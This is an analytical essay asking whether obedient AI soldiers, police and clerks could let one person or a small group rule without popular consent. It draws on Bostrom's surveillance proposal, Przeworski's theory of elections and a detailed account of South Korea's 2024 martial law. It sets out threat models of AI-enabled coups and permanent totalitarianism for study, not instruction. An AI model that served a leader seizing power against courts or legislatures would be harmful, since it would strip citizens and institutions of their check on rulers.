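# Could AI let a government rule without soldiers, police or voters? The arguments for and against

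## What the argument says

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously the forecast that a ruler who had machines for soldiers, police officers and clerks would not need anybody's consent. Governments have always depended on recruits to fight, officers to make arrests, officials to keep the files, and a working population to pay for all of it. These people can work slowly, desert, strike or refuse. If AI systems did their work instead, a very small group might control a whole country, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship.

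The idea predates today's AI. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt passed on a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was far too early, but robot soldiers mattered to her theory. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* explains that, for Arendt, power draws citizens to work with a government, while violence tries to force them. She held that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and its informers. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reprints the passage, in which she allowed one exception, that robot soldiers might let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he pleased.

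Her exception covers only killing, though, not work such as collecting taxes or running a port. The present-day version of the argument goes further because AI systems can also do office work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that dictators today depend on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and suppress revolts, and that a dissatisfied coalition can drop its leader. AI that followed the dictator's commands could take over both jobs.

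The end point would be a centralised AI state, in which AI systems commanded by one person or a small group do most of the administration and most of the work of the coercive apparatus (the army, police and intelligence services). Such a state could arise through a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually from inside the state. It could also arise through a self-coup, in which a leader who lawfully holds office seizes powers the law doesn't grant, as when an elected president shuts down the legislature. Or a government could replace its staff with AI systems one department at a time, without any seizure of power.

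Rulers know that their own soldiers are a danger to them. Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces so that no one commander or unit can overthrow the ruler. A ruler who does this has an obvious motive to prefer machines to human soldiers.

Institutional checks are the powers of legislatures, courts, auditors and lower governments to stop or reverse what a leader does. These powers can't stop a leader on their own. A court, for example, has no troops, so its ruling stops a president only if officials and officers act on it. The formal checks are also weak in the areas where they matter most. According to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought (a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI), legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee military, intelligence and surveillance work, much of which is secret.

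### The five premises

The dependence argument is the claim that rulers' need for many people's cooperation restrains them, and that AI would end this need. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Every ruler needs many people, to fight, police, administer and pay taxes.
2. Those people can therefore refuse.
3. AI can do their work.
4. AI will obey whoever commands it.
5. One person or a small group can hold that command.

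Together, these five premises imply that a few people could rule a country without the help of nearly everyone else in it, but the argument fails if any one of them is false.

The argument depends on rulers having needed many people. If they never did, AI would not remove a restraint on them, and democracy must have had other causes. We can test this against the history of mass armies and the vote. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, gives the standard account, in which gunpowder ended the dominance of the armoured knight and made ordinary men worth consulting. One commenter on the essay objected that longbows, pikes and guns had beaten the knights by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed.

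The argument depends on people actually refusing orders at least some of the time. If soldiers fire on crowds whenever a commander tells them to, replacing them with machines changes little for the crowd. Two cases to compare are South Korea in 2024, where commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Iran in 2026, where troops fired. Forethought also counts less dramatic forms of resistance, such as officials who "slow-roll" an order, and the friction of a large bureaucracy, which holds a leader back even when nobody in it means to resist. AI could remove that friction without anyone noticing that it had been a safeguard.

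Whether AI can do the work that people now do for a government is partly an engineering question. Ukraine's drones are a test case for soldiers, China's automated surveillance for police, and the United Arab Emirates' plan to put AI agents into government for clerks. Taxpayers are harder to replace, because a ruler can do without them only if machines also produce the wealth. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the possibility that control over automated infrastructure will come to matter more than taxes from a broad labour force. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a slow loss of citizens' bargaining power, is the paper to check that possibility against.

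People also disagree about what "their work" includes. Another commenter on the same essay argued that the hard part of an occupation is convincing the conquered that the government is legitimate, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. On this view, no number of machines could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler were willing to kill or expel nearly everyone nearby. The reply was that a ruler who lives off mines and robots no longer cares whether people are convinced. The two sides differ only in how ruthless they expect the ruler to be, and better robots won't settle that. The objection does show that a ruler who no longer needs people's help might still need them not to resist, which would leave the population with some leverage, though less than before.

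Much AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend, and success would make premise 4, that AI obeys whoever commands it, more true. Forethought says that a perfectly aligned AI that loyally serves someone staging a coup is still a catastrophe. One proposed solution is law-following AI, which developers train to refuse instructions that break the law, whoever gives them. This would restore the capacity to refuse orders within the state, through software rather than people. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon tests who gets to decide what a military's AI will refuse.

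Finally, a few people must be able to control the machines. If running them takes thousands of engineers, or if several officials must each consent, the ruler depends on those people instead of on soldiers, police and voters. Forethought's scenario of a coup carried out with AI is the test of whether a few people could manage it. The Emirates' plan would depend on engineers, which is a reason to doubt that they could.

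AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on other people without ending it. A ruler who needs ten thousand loyal people, where a predecessor needed a million, still depends on them, but a state can pay ten thousand people very well and watch them very closely.

### Predicting such a state and wanting one

The dependence argument concerns what could happen. Whether a centralised AI state *should* exist is a separate question, and people can answer the two differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse think loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could arrive, and they want institutions in place to prevent the resulting concentration of power. Others, including the Emirates' government, want AI to administer the state because they expect it to be more efficient, but greater efficiency wouldn't justify putting coercion under one man's command.

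The strongest argument for deliberately building much of the machinery is about survival. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. A real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Nobody in 1933 knew that the easier method was impossible, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that it was.

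Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably watch and stop individuals, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

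Bostrom then rules out the alternatives one by one. If one person in a million belongs to the destructive few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", a world of eight billion has 8,000 of them, and he finds it plausible that the share is higher. The threat of punishment does not deter them. Secrecy fails because other scientists will rediscover what the first one hid. Controls on materials fail when the materials are in every kitchen. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows in advance whether a disaster would take one such person or thousands. The remaining option is to catch each of them before they act.

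Bostrom sketches a version of this that he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, so it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to be in place before the dangerous discovery, because there might be only hours of warning. A single state that opted out could be enough for disaster, so he argues that global governance strong enough to make every state take part would also be needed.

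In this system, people staff the monitoring stations around the clock, and both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse, so it is not yet a centralised AI state. But AI does the sorting, and if it also made the officers' decisions, the only difference left would be who gave the orders.

### Bostrom's reservations and the reply

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He presents the argument as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but says other reasons might outweigh it and gives no overall verdict. Among other drawbacks, he notes that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody might activate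 it.

Readers have disagreed about how much Bostrom is recommending, including in a long exchange about a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good even if survival were all that mattered. Vaccines or protective equipment might deal with an engineered plague, and a state with total surveillance could stay rich and powerful without stopping one. A commenter replied that Bostrom is describing a case in which, by assumption, such defences fail. That is correct, and it answers the objection about vaccines and protective equipment. But it also means that the recommendation is only as strong as the chance that such a technology exists, which nobody can estimate well. The objection about the state's incentives still holds, because a government able to prevent a catastrophe may have other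 priorities.

The main reply to Bostrom is that people can recover from a surveillance state that collapses after twenty years, but the same technology might produce one that never collapses.

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the reasoning on Econlib (2005) while describing his chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. The big totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, China loosened up under Deng Xiaoping after Mao, and Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck, and he answers that it depends on succession. A regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, but as long as freer countries exist, a regime that wants to keep up with them must expose its future leaders to those countries' demoralising influence. He therefore sees danger in any technology that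 helps to solve the succession problem and in any movement towards world government.

Bostrom's remedy calls for global governance, and AI might supply the technology for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep staffing itself with fresh copies, which would stay loyal after the founder died. A permanent tyranny would still have to gain dominance over a large part of the world and then eliminate outside rivals, internal resistance and social change, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. It notes that no past regime came close. Caplan, quoted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted he was guessing, and the figure deserves less weight than the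 mechanism behind it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may itself create people who want everything destroyed. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humankind, which is weak evidence because it is fiction. Bostrom's own arithmetic also weakens the point, because if halving the number of would-be destroyers barely lowers the risk, doubling it should not raise the risk by much. Ćirković's alternative is to map possible technologies in advance and identify the catastrophic ones, Bostrom's "black balls", before anyone invents them. That would help if forecasters could do it, though not with a discovery that somebody had already published.

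In response to the fear of permanence, Bostrom suggests that designers could build the surveillance system so that it operates only with permission from several independent parties, and so that each official sees only what the task requires. This is an attempt to make premise 5 of the dependence argument false by ensuring that no small group can hold the command. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He leaves the question of how likely the safeguards are to work in practice to further study. They would have to keep working under every later government, including one that wanted to remove them.

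## Mass armies, the vote, and why losers accept elections

Premise 1 of the dependence argument, that every ruler needs many people, is a claim about history. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* supports it by briefly surveying about five thousand years. Athens became a democracy roughly halfway through that period. The Roman Republic mixed democracy with aristocracy until it became an empire, and for some 1,500 years after that, democracies survived only as towns, minor powers or parts of larger autocracies. In the last 500 years, democracies have come to dominate the world. The essay links their rise to guns defeating armoured knights.

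It treats the gun as one of three standard explanations. Another is that people will pay higher taxes to a state they regard as their own, so democracies can afford more. The third is that a movement strong enough to win a civil war can usually win an election, so it has no need to fight.

According to the essay, the military advantage may not last, because the next generation of armed forces will probably depend on operational knowledge and mass-produced smart weapons, which an unpopular state might be able to produce as easily as a popular one. Empires used to recruit enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they policed, because they expected outsiders to be more willing to be brutal. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, would give any government enforcers of that kind. Mass protests might become easy to ignore,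 although a single hacker or saboteur could still disrupt large systems.

Some commenters on the essay thought it had focused on the wrong kind of soldier. One argued that liberty comes from a class of well-trained fighters, like the heavy infantry of Athens, who are too many to consult except by a vote and educated enough to organise. Another pointed to the Athenian warship, the trireme, whose skilled rowers were mostly men of the middle and lower classes. The first commenter thought the future depends on who the decisive fighter turns out to be. If it is a young engineer with a drone, states will need the loyalty of a large class of them. If it is an executive with a frontier AI model, states will need at most a few hundred powerful people in technology and some thousands or tens of thousands of engineers.

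### Did conscripts win the vote?

In 1910 voters made up 22 per cent of the population in Germany, 18 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in Italy. By 1920, after a war fought by millions of conscripts, all three had greatly widened the vote. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) uses a mathematical model to explain why a ruling elite would give up power at such a moment.

In the model, the elite can force poor men into the army but cannot fully observe whether they fight hard. The men will fight hard only if they expect to gain from it. The elite could promise them a share of its income, but the soldiers know it will have every reason to break that promise once a long peace looks likely. The vote solves this problem because voters can set taxes themselves. The elite keeps its promise of the vote because the years just after a war are dangerous, and soldiers it had cheated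 would not fight the next war.

Whether the elite offers the vote depends on how much of the country's income a defeat would destroy. If the loss would be small, the elite concedes nothing. If it would be enormous, a promise of money is enough, because everyone can see that the elite would not dare to break it. Democracy results only if the loss would be moderate and fighting is such a burden on the soldiers that a modest payment won't satisfy them.

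Ticchi and Vindigni illustrate this with case histories. Prussia lay exposed in the middle of Europe. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, it abolished serfdom and introduced conscription. In the 1880s Bismarck gave Germany sickness, accident and old-age insurance, but Prussia's weighted voting system kept real power with landowners and industrialists until the end of the First World War. The sea protected Britain, where Parliament raised the number of qualified voters from 8 million to 21 million in 1918. Latin America and Africa had few mass wars in the twentieth century, so in Ticchi and Vindigni's view their elites never had to offer welfare or a secure democracy.

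The cases fit the model well, but Ticchi and Vindigni chose them as illustrations, inferred the size of each threat largely from geography, and did no statistical test. Britain had also widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a conscript army. Ticchi and Vindigni accept other explanations for those reforms, such as fear of revolution and conflict within the elite.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) ran a test in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using data that begin in 1817. They left out each country's years in which all men could already vote, which reduced 9,480 observations to 1,371. In those that remained, the vote was extended to men of further social classes 47 times. They then estimated how likely an extension was in a given year, allowing for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and revenue from oil and minerals.

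Without conscription, the yearly chance was about 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation, and 11.9 per cent in wartime. Conscription had no such link with reforms that gave the vote only to women, as one would expect if the vote was given in return for military service. The finding rests on only 47 events, and no statistical method can fully rule out an unmeasured cause. However, the result held in several alternative versions of the test.

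The same study found much less support for larger claims about citizen armies. Conscription did not make a transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war, when armed men coming home could have threatened a revolution. It also did not protect democracies from breakdown or coups. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. When part of the French army tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle, conscripts refused to obey their superiors and the attempt failed, but Ingesson and colleagues regard this as an exception. Conscripts do not necessarily oppose a coup, and those who do may find it hard to coordinate a refusal.

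Some researchers think the vote had less to do with soldiers. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how much each government had to fear revolution at home. They found strong support for the idea that this fear led to reform. *Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) proposes instead that elites let poorer citizens decide military spending to gain an advantage over rival countries, because those citizens pay less of the tax and will therefore arm more heavily.

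The dependence argument is much the same whether governments feared that soldiers would shirk or that workers would revolt. In both cases, they gave ordinary people the vote because those people could harm them, and machines that replaced soldiers and police would reduce both dangers. The third explanation supports the argument less, because in it the elite wants voters for their willingness to spend, and machines would not obviously change that.

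### Guns without votes, and votes without conscription

Even if the gun made ordinary men powerful, hardly any country let most of them vote until the nineteenth or twentieth century, long after armies had adopted guns.

Part of the answer is that railways, rather than guns, made mass armies possible. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, an army of millions was impossible whatever its weapons, because soldiers could walk to a battle but somebody had to carry their supplies. Armies therefore mostly lived off the land they crossed, and Napoleon's moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed still.

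The researchers compared 443 country-years of war before and after three dates. They found no clear change after 1789, when the nation in arms is supposed to have begun with the French Revolution. After 1859, when railways first played a large part in a campaign, wartime armies were larger by about 2 million men on average, and the share of the population in uniform rose by about 2 percentage points. That share fell by about as much after 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became effective. In a more direct test, each additional thousand kilometres of railway track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, and countries with cruise missiles had smaller armies.

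The missile result is less secure, because the great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and the same countries acquired many other new weapons in those years, including nuclear ones. Excluding both world wars also changes the results substantially. But the railway explains much of the delay. Ordinary men became valuable to the state in very large numbers only in the later nineteenth century, and the major extensions of the vote followed within two or three generations.

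A mass army was not enough to bring democracy. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1873 in Japan, 1874 in Russia and 1953 in China. Japan did not give all adult men the vote until 1925, and the military dominated the country within a decade or so. Russia went from tsars to a one-party state, and mainland China has held no competitive national elections since 1953. A government that needs soldiers can also motivate them with land, pensions, nationalism or fear.

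The end of conscription is a harder test for the rifleman thesis. Britain ended its draft in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. If governments had been honouring a bargain with their conscripts, they should have begun to break it once they no longer needed conscripts. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has held regular elections ever since.

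Defenders of the thesis can answer that these governments still depended on people. Volunteers can refuse orders just as conscripts can, and so can Costa Rica's police. All of these governments also needed workers and taxpayers, whose leverage could shrink if AI did most of the work. This is a fair reply, but it changes the thesis. Mass armies may have helped win the vote, but something else has kept it in place for the past half-century.

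### Why losers obey

The political scientist Adam Przeworski has spent much of his career studying why losers accept elections. His 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* defines democracy as no more than a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. He thinks even this is close to miraculous, because it means that people with guns obey people without them.

To explain it, he imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one. The winners take more than half of whatever there is to share, the losers get the rest, and the winners must toss the coin again when their term ends. Nobody rules by consent, and no government has to please voters, because its conduct doesn't affect the toss. Both sides may still follow the rules. The losers might do better today by rebelling, but they do better over time by waiting if they have a good enough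 chance of winning a later toss and winning will be worth enough. The winners may choose to risk losing office rather than provoke a rebellion by cancelling the next toss.

Elections last only if both sides expect more from continuing to hold them than from fighting. Przeworski argues that the two sides can't replace elections with an agreement to divide everything according to their strength, because no agreement can cover every situation that might arise, and somebody has to decide the rest. A permanent ruler with that power would use it to weaken everyone else until the agreement was worthless. Elections prevent this by letting the power change hands.

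Real countries vote, and he thinks a vote, unlike a coin toss, counts potential fighters. If all citizens are about equally strong, an election shows each side how a war would probably go. The losers learn that they would face a larger force, and the winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they took too much. Dictators have no such count, so they need secret police to find out how much resistance they would face.

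He also saw that this stops holding when war becomes "professionalized and technical". Having more people then no longer means having more physical force, so an election result no longer predicts who would win a fight. He did not have AI in mind, but an automated army would be the extreme case. Votes would still show who was angry and about what, but a ruler with such an army might not need to care.

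Later work has made the role of force more explicit. *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism* (Przeworski, Rivero and Xi, 2015) concludes that whether elections can settle conflicts depends on the balance of military force, how sharply the society is divided, and institutions that moderate what the winners do. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) starts from a model in which citizens can always protest or rebel. Automation would threaten that assumption, because protests are much less dangerous to a government that can suppress them with machines, which will not join the protesters, instead of soldiers.

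### A worked illustration

The loser's side of this reasoning fits into one line. Suppose that holding power is worth 1 and being out of power is worth 0. Let p be the loser's chance of returning to power by election, q its chance of holding power by force, and c the cost of fighting. The loser complies if

p ≥ q − c

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real country. The loser is best thought of as a sitting president who has just lost an election, since an opposition party rarely commands an army.

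| Situation | p | q | c | q − c | What the loser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army of people | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Complies |
| An automated army that the loser alone commands | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Defies |
| An automated army under divided command | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | Complies |

With a human army, the president has an even chance of keeping power by force, because some units may refuse and others may change sides. Fighting is also expensive, so defiance is worth only 0.3 to the president. Waiting for the next election is worth 0.4, so the president leaves office.

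If a president has sole command of an automated army, defying an election loss almost always succeeds and does the president little harm. Defiance is now worth 0.85, so a president would choose to leave only with at least an 85 per cent chance of winning the next election.

Command could be divided by requiring several officials to approve any use of the machines inside the country, for example, or by having separate forces answer to separate authorities. The machines would be just as capable, but the president could no longer count on them. The chance of success falls back to 0.5, so defiance is worth 0.35 and the president complies.

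In this example, who holds command matters more than automation. The value of defiance is 0.55 higher with an automated army under one person than with an army of people. Of that increase, 0.4 comes from the president's greater certainty of being obeyed and 0.15 from smaller losses from fighting.

The cost of fighting, c, still matters when command is divided. If a seizure of power has an even chance of success (q = 0.5) and the president has a 40 per cent chance of returning by election, the president complies only as long as c is at least 0.1. If machines reduced c almost to zero, the president would be tempted to seize power. Divided command therefore has to keep c high enough as well as make success uncertain, which it might do if the other authorities could fight back.

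Coup-proofing divides command among the ruler's subordinates but leaves all of it under his control, so it does not provide this kind of division. Elections bind the ruler only if someone he cannot dismiss can withhold part of the force.

Costa Rica's case also makes more sense in these terms. Without an army, no party has a good chance of holding power by force, so q is low for all of them. Automating an army also makes soldiers unnecessary, but it raises a defeated president's chance of staying in power by force, whereas abolishing the army lowers it.

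The formula can mislead if we look only at whether the loser complies. Suppose the winning government has sole command of an automated army. The opposition would have almost no chance of succeeding by force, so it would accept any result, even one that left it no hope of ever winning again. The country would be peaceful, but no longer because of elections. This is why Przeworski's full account also requires that the winners find it worthwhile to hold the next election.

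### What the model leaves out

The formula treats a party as one person who calculates. But a president needs lawyers, ministers and officers to go along with him or her, and some of them believe that a government that loses an election should leave. Such beliefs could make p ≥ q − c irrelevant, because people who think defiance is wrong don't calculate whether it would benefit them.

Przeworski doubts that belief matters much. In the 1999 essay he writes that he knows of no evidence that taking part in an election makes people more willing to obey its result. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* he argues that cultural explanations are very unlikely to be right and that self-interest is sufficient. His main evidence is that democracies last longer in richer countries. In the data he had in 1999, a democracy with an income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 prices, adjusted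 for purchasing power) had an expected life of about eight years, while no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. This fits the formula, since the other parties then have little chance of returning to power. The effect of income might fit too, if people in rich countries have more to lose from a civil war, but it could equally reflect education or habits that tend to come with wealth.

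There is some evidence that accepting election results becomes a habit. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) reports that a country's first change of government through an election is rare and difficult, and that each change makes further ones more likely. This could mean that people come to believe in the rules. It could also mean that losers have learnt from experience that the other side will let them return to power, in which case the habit is only a higher p. We can't tell which explanation is right from the record of past handovers, but the difference would matter if a president had an automated army. A president who believed in the rules might still accept defeat when defiance had become easy, while one who had accepted it only out of self-interest would reconsider as soon as the odds changed.

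The idea of a secure democracy is partly about what people believe. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* recounts that Przeworski called a democracy consolidated when "no one can imagine acting outside the democratic institutions". His reasoning implies that such a democracy could still break down if a powerful group stopped finding it worthwhile to comply, although political scientists took his definition to mean that consolidated democracies would stay that way.

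The formula also leaves out how bad defeat would be for the loser. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office has more to lose than one who expects to retire, and may fight even with poor odds. In a diary of current politics, Adam Przeworski recalls his theory as requiring that governments not make defeat too harmful to the losers. He adds that neither his models nor his statistics equip him to understand the events he is watching.

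## South Korea in 2024 and Iran in 2026: troops that refused and troops that fired

Premise 2 of the dependence argument is that the people a ruler needs can refuse him. South Korea provides unusually good evidence on this because its crisis lasted one night, officers at every level had to decide quickly whether to obey, and many have since testified.

By late 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol was at odds with an opposition-controlled National Assembly. Since he took office the Assembly had brought 22 impeachment motions against officials, and it was now cutting his budget. On 3 December he attempted a self-coup by declaring martial law, which no South Korean president had done since 1980.

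### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:23 p.m., according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. The decree that followed banned all activity by the National Assembly, regional assemblies and political parties. But the constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority of its 300 members, so the outcome depended on whether 151 legislators could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers stopped them.

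Politicians acted first. At 10:40 the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, was livestreaming his drive to the Assembly and calling on legislators and protesters to join him, according to the AFP timeline in Dawn. About five minutes later the leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, promised to stop the decree "together with fellow Koreans", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). By 11:15 legislators were hurrying to the building, and protesters outside were shouting at the soldiers and police to withdraw.

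The police mostly did as Yoon wanted. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, he telephoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade. Some legislators climbed over the wall and others never got in. But Cho did not carry out a further order to arrest legislators, the legal scholar Yoomin Won writes in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025).

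Won's column also describes several officers who slowed the army down. Helicopters carrying troops needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, starting at 10:46, because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. His refusals delayed the troops by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring the legislators out, but he told his soldiers not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. At the military's counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers without a proper legal basis. Another military lawyer told the Army's 1st Corps that its orders were illegal, and the 1st Corps sent no troops, though other corps did.

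Special forces still got into the building by breaking windows. Yoon phoned their commander, Kwak Jong-keun. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag everyone out because the legislators did not yet seem to have a quorum. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, maintained that he had told commanders to remove "yowon" (commandos), not "euiwon" (lawmakers). The Korea Times (2025) reported that Kwak called this false.

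Kwak asked his field commanders whether they should fire warning shots or cut off the electricity, and they said no. The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee* also quotes Kim Hyun-tae, who led the special forces unit at the scene. Kim said he had warned Kwak that pushing further would be dangerous, and that Kwak had told him not to proceed.

One brigade commander testified that Kwak passed on the order to break down the door between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m., according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Minutes later, at 1:02, the 190 legislators present voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew soon afterwards, and the government formally lifted the decree at about 4:30.

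### Officers who obeyed and then stopped

Forethought says the Korean commanders' refusals "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". The court cases support this, but they also show that many of these commanders had helped the self-coup before they began to resist it.

Kwak had sent the special forces to the Assembly, and in September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Kim Hyun-tae received 12 years for his part in sealing off the building, and prosecutors had accused him of leading the troops who broke its windows and shut off its power, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). Cho Ji-ho, the police chief who made no arrests, also received 12 years. His judge noted that the police had let soldiers into the compound while keeping legislators out, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister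 gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) reports.

Colonel Cho's case is the hardest to classify. One special prosecutor considered his conduct passive, or even a refusal, and did not charge him. A second indicted him in August 2026, alleging that he sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and did not promptly withdraw them when the order came to remove legislators. Cho says he took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and held his men at the bridge on purpose. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* sets out both positions. No court has yet decided between them, so the most famous refusal of that night is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

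Even so, two courts concluded that the soldiers' reluctance mattered. The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The judges who sentenced five senior commanders in September 2026 gave the same two reasons why the capital's troops had not used direct force (Choi Ki-chul, iNews24, 2026). They noted in one general's favour that he had told his troops to go unarmed, and in another's that he had forbidden the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds.

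Hardly anyone mutinied. Officers asked what an order was for, waited for further instructions, or did only the first half of a task. A government might not record this kind of resistance as disobedience.

### The same night with machines that obey

Suppose that Yoon had commanded drones and ground robots that carried out his orders at once, and that everything else had been the same.

The announcement would have been the same, since it required only a television camera. The first change would have come at 10:46 p.m., when the helicopters asked for clearance. Won writes that they landed at 11:40 p.m., while AFP's timeline gives 12:27 a.m. Without the 40-minute delay, they would have landed at about 11:00 by Won's account, before most legislators arrived. By AFP's, they would have landed at about 11:47, which would still have left troops an hour and a quarter to clear the building before the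 vote.

Machines would probably have made the blockade tighter too. The 190 legislators who voted were only 39 more than they needed, so a cordon that kept out another 40 would have prevented the vote. Police had orders to stop everyone but still let legislators climb over the walls. Machines watching the whole fence might have stopped enough of them, though they would have had to use force on well-known politicians, some of whom were filming.

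Reluctance mattered most at the door of the chamber, where the field commanders refused to send their troops in. Obedient machines would have gone in, and the 1:02 vote would not have happened unless the people barricading the entrances had been able to hold them off.

Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports testimony from an officer who overheard Yoon's calls to the capital's commander. The officer said Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, told them to break down the door with gunfire if necessary, and said he could declare martial law two or three more times. Yoon's lawyers have denied the allegations about martial law. If the officer is right, the vote worked because the soldiers treated it as a reason to leave, which machines that obeyed only Yoon would not have done.

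An obedient force would therefore probably have prevented the vote that night, but Yoon might still have lost power. The court that convicted him of insurrection found that his plan was not very sophisticated and that there were efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. If some of that restraint was ordered from above, obedient machines would have followed those orders too. Both main parties would also have opposed Yoon, and the whole economy would still have depended on people who could strike.

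### Impeachment, judgment and arrest

After that night, it was up to legislators and judges to remove Yoon. A first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, with three abstentions and eight invalid ballots (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Impeachment needs 200 votes, more than the opposition had, so some members of Yoon's own party must have voted for it. By then large crowds were demanding his removal.

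The Constitutional Court held 11 hearings and examined 16 witnesses, according to Eungi Hong, a judge, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Yoon argued that he had declared martial law only to warn about the opposition's conduct. The court ruled that the law does not allow martial law for that purpose. On 4 April 2025 all eight sitting justices voted to remove him, two more than the six votes needed. Lee Jae-myung won the early presidential election in June.

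Soldiers' reluctance gave the National Assembly and the Constitutional Court the chance to act, but it does not explain what they decided. Some legislators from Yoon's own party had to break with him, and the justices had to agree on a verdict in a divided country. Otherwise, Yoon would have returned to office with the power to appoint new commanders.

The institutions still needed people to enforce their decisions. In January 2025 Yoon used the presidential security service to resist arrest, and some armed men obeyed him for a time, but investigators took him into custody that month. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for resisting arrest and related offences, including falsifying the martial law proclamation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

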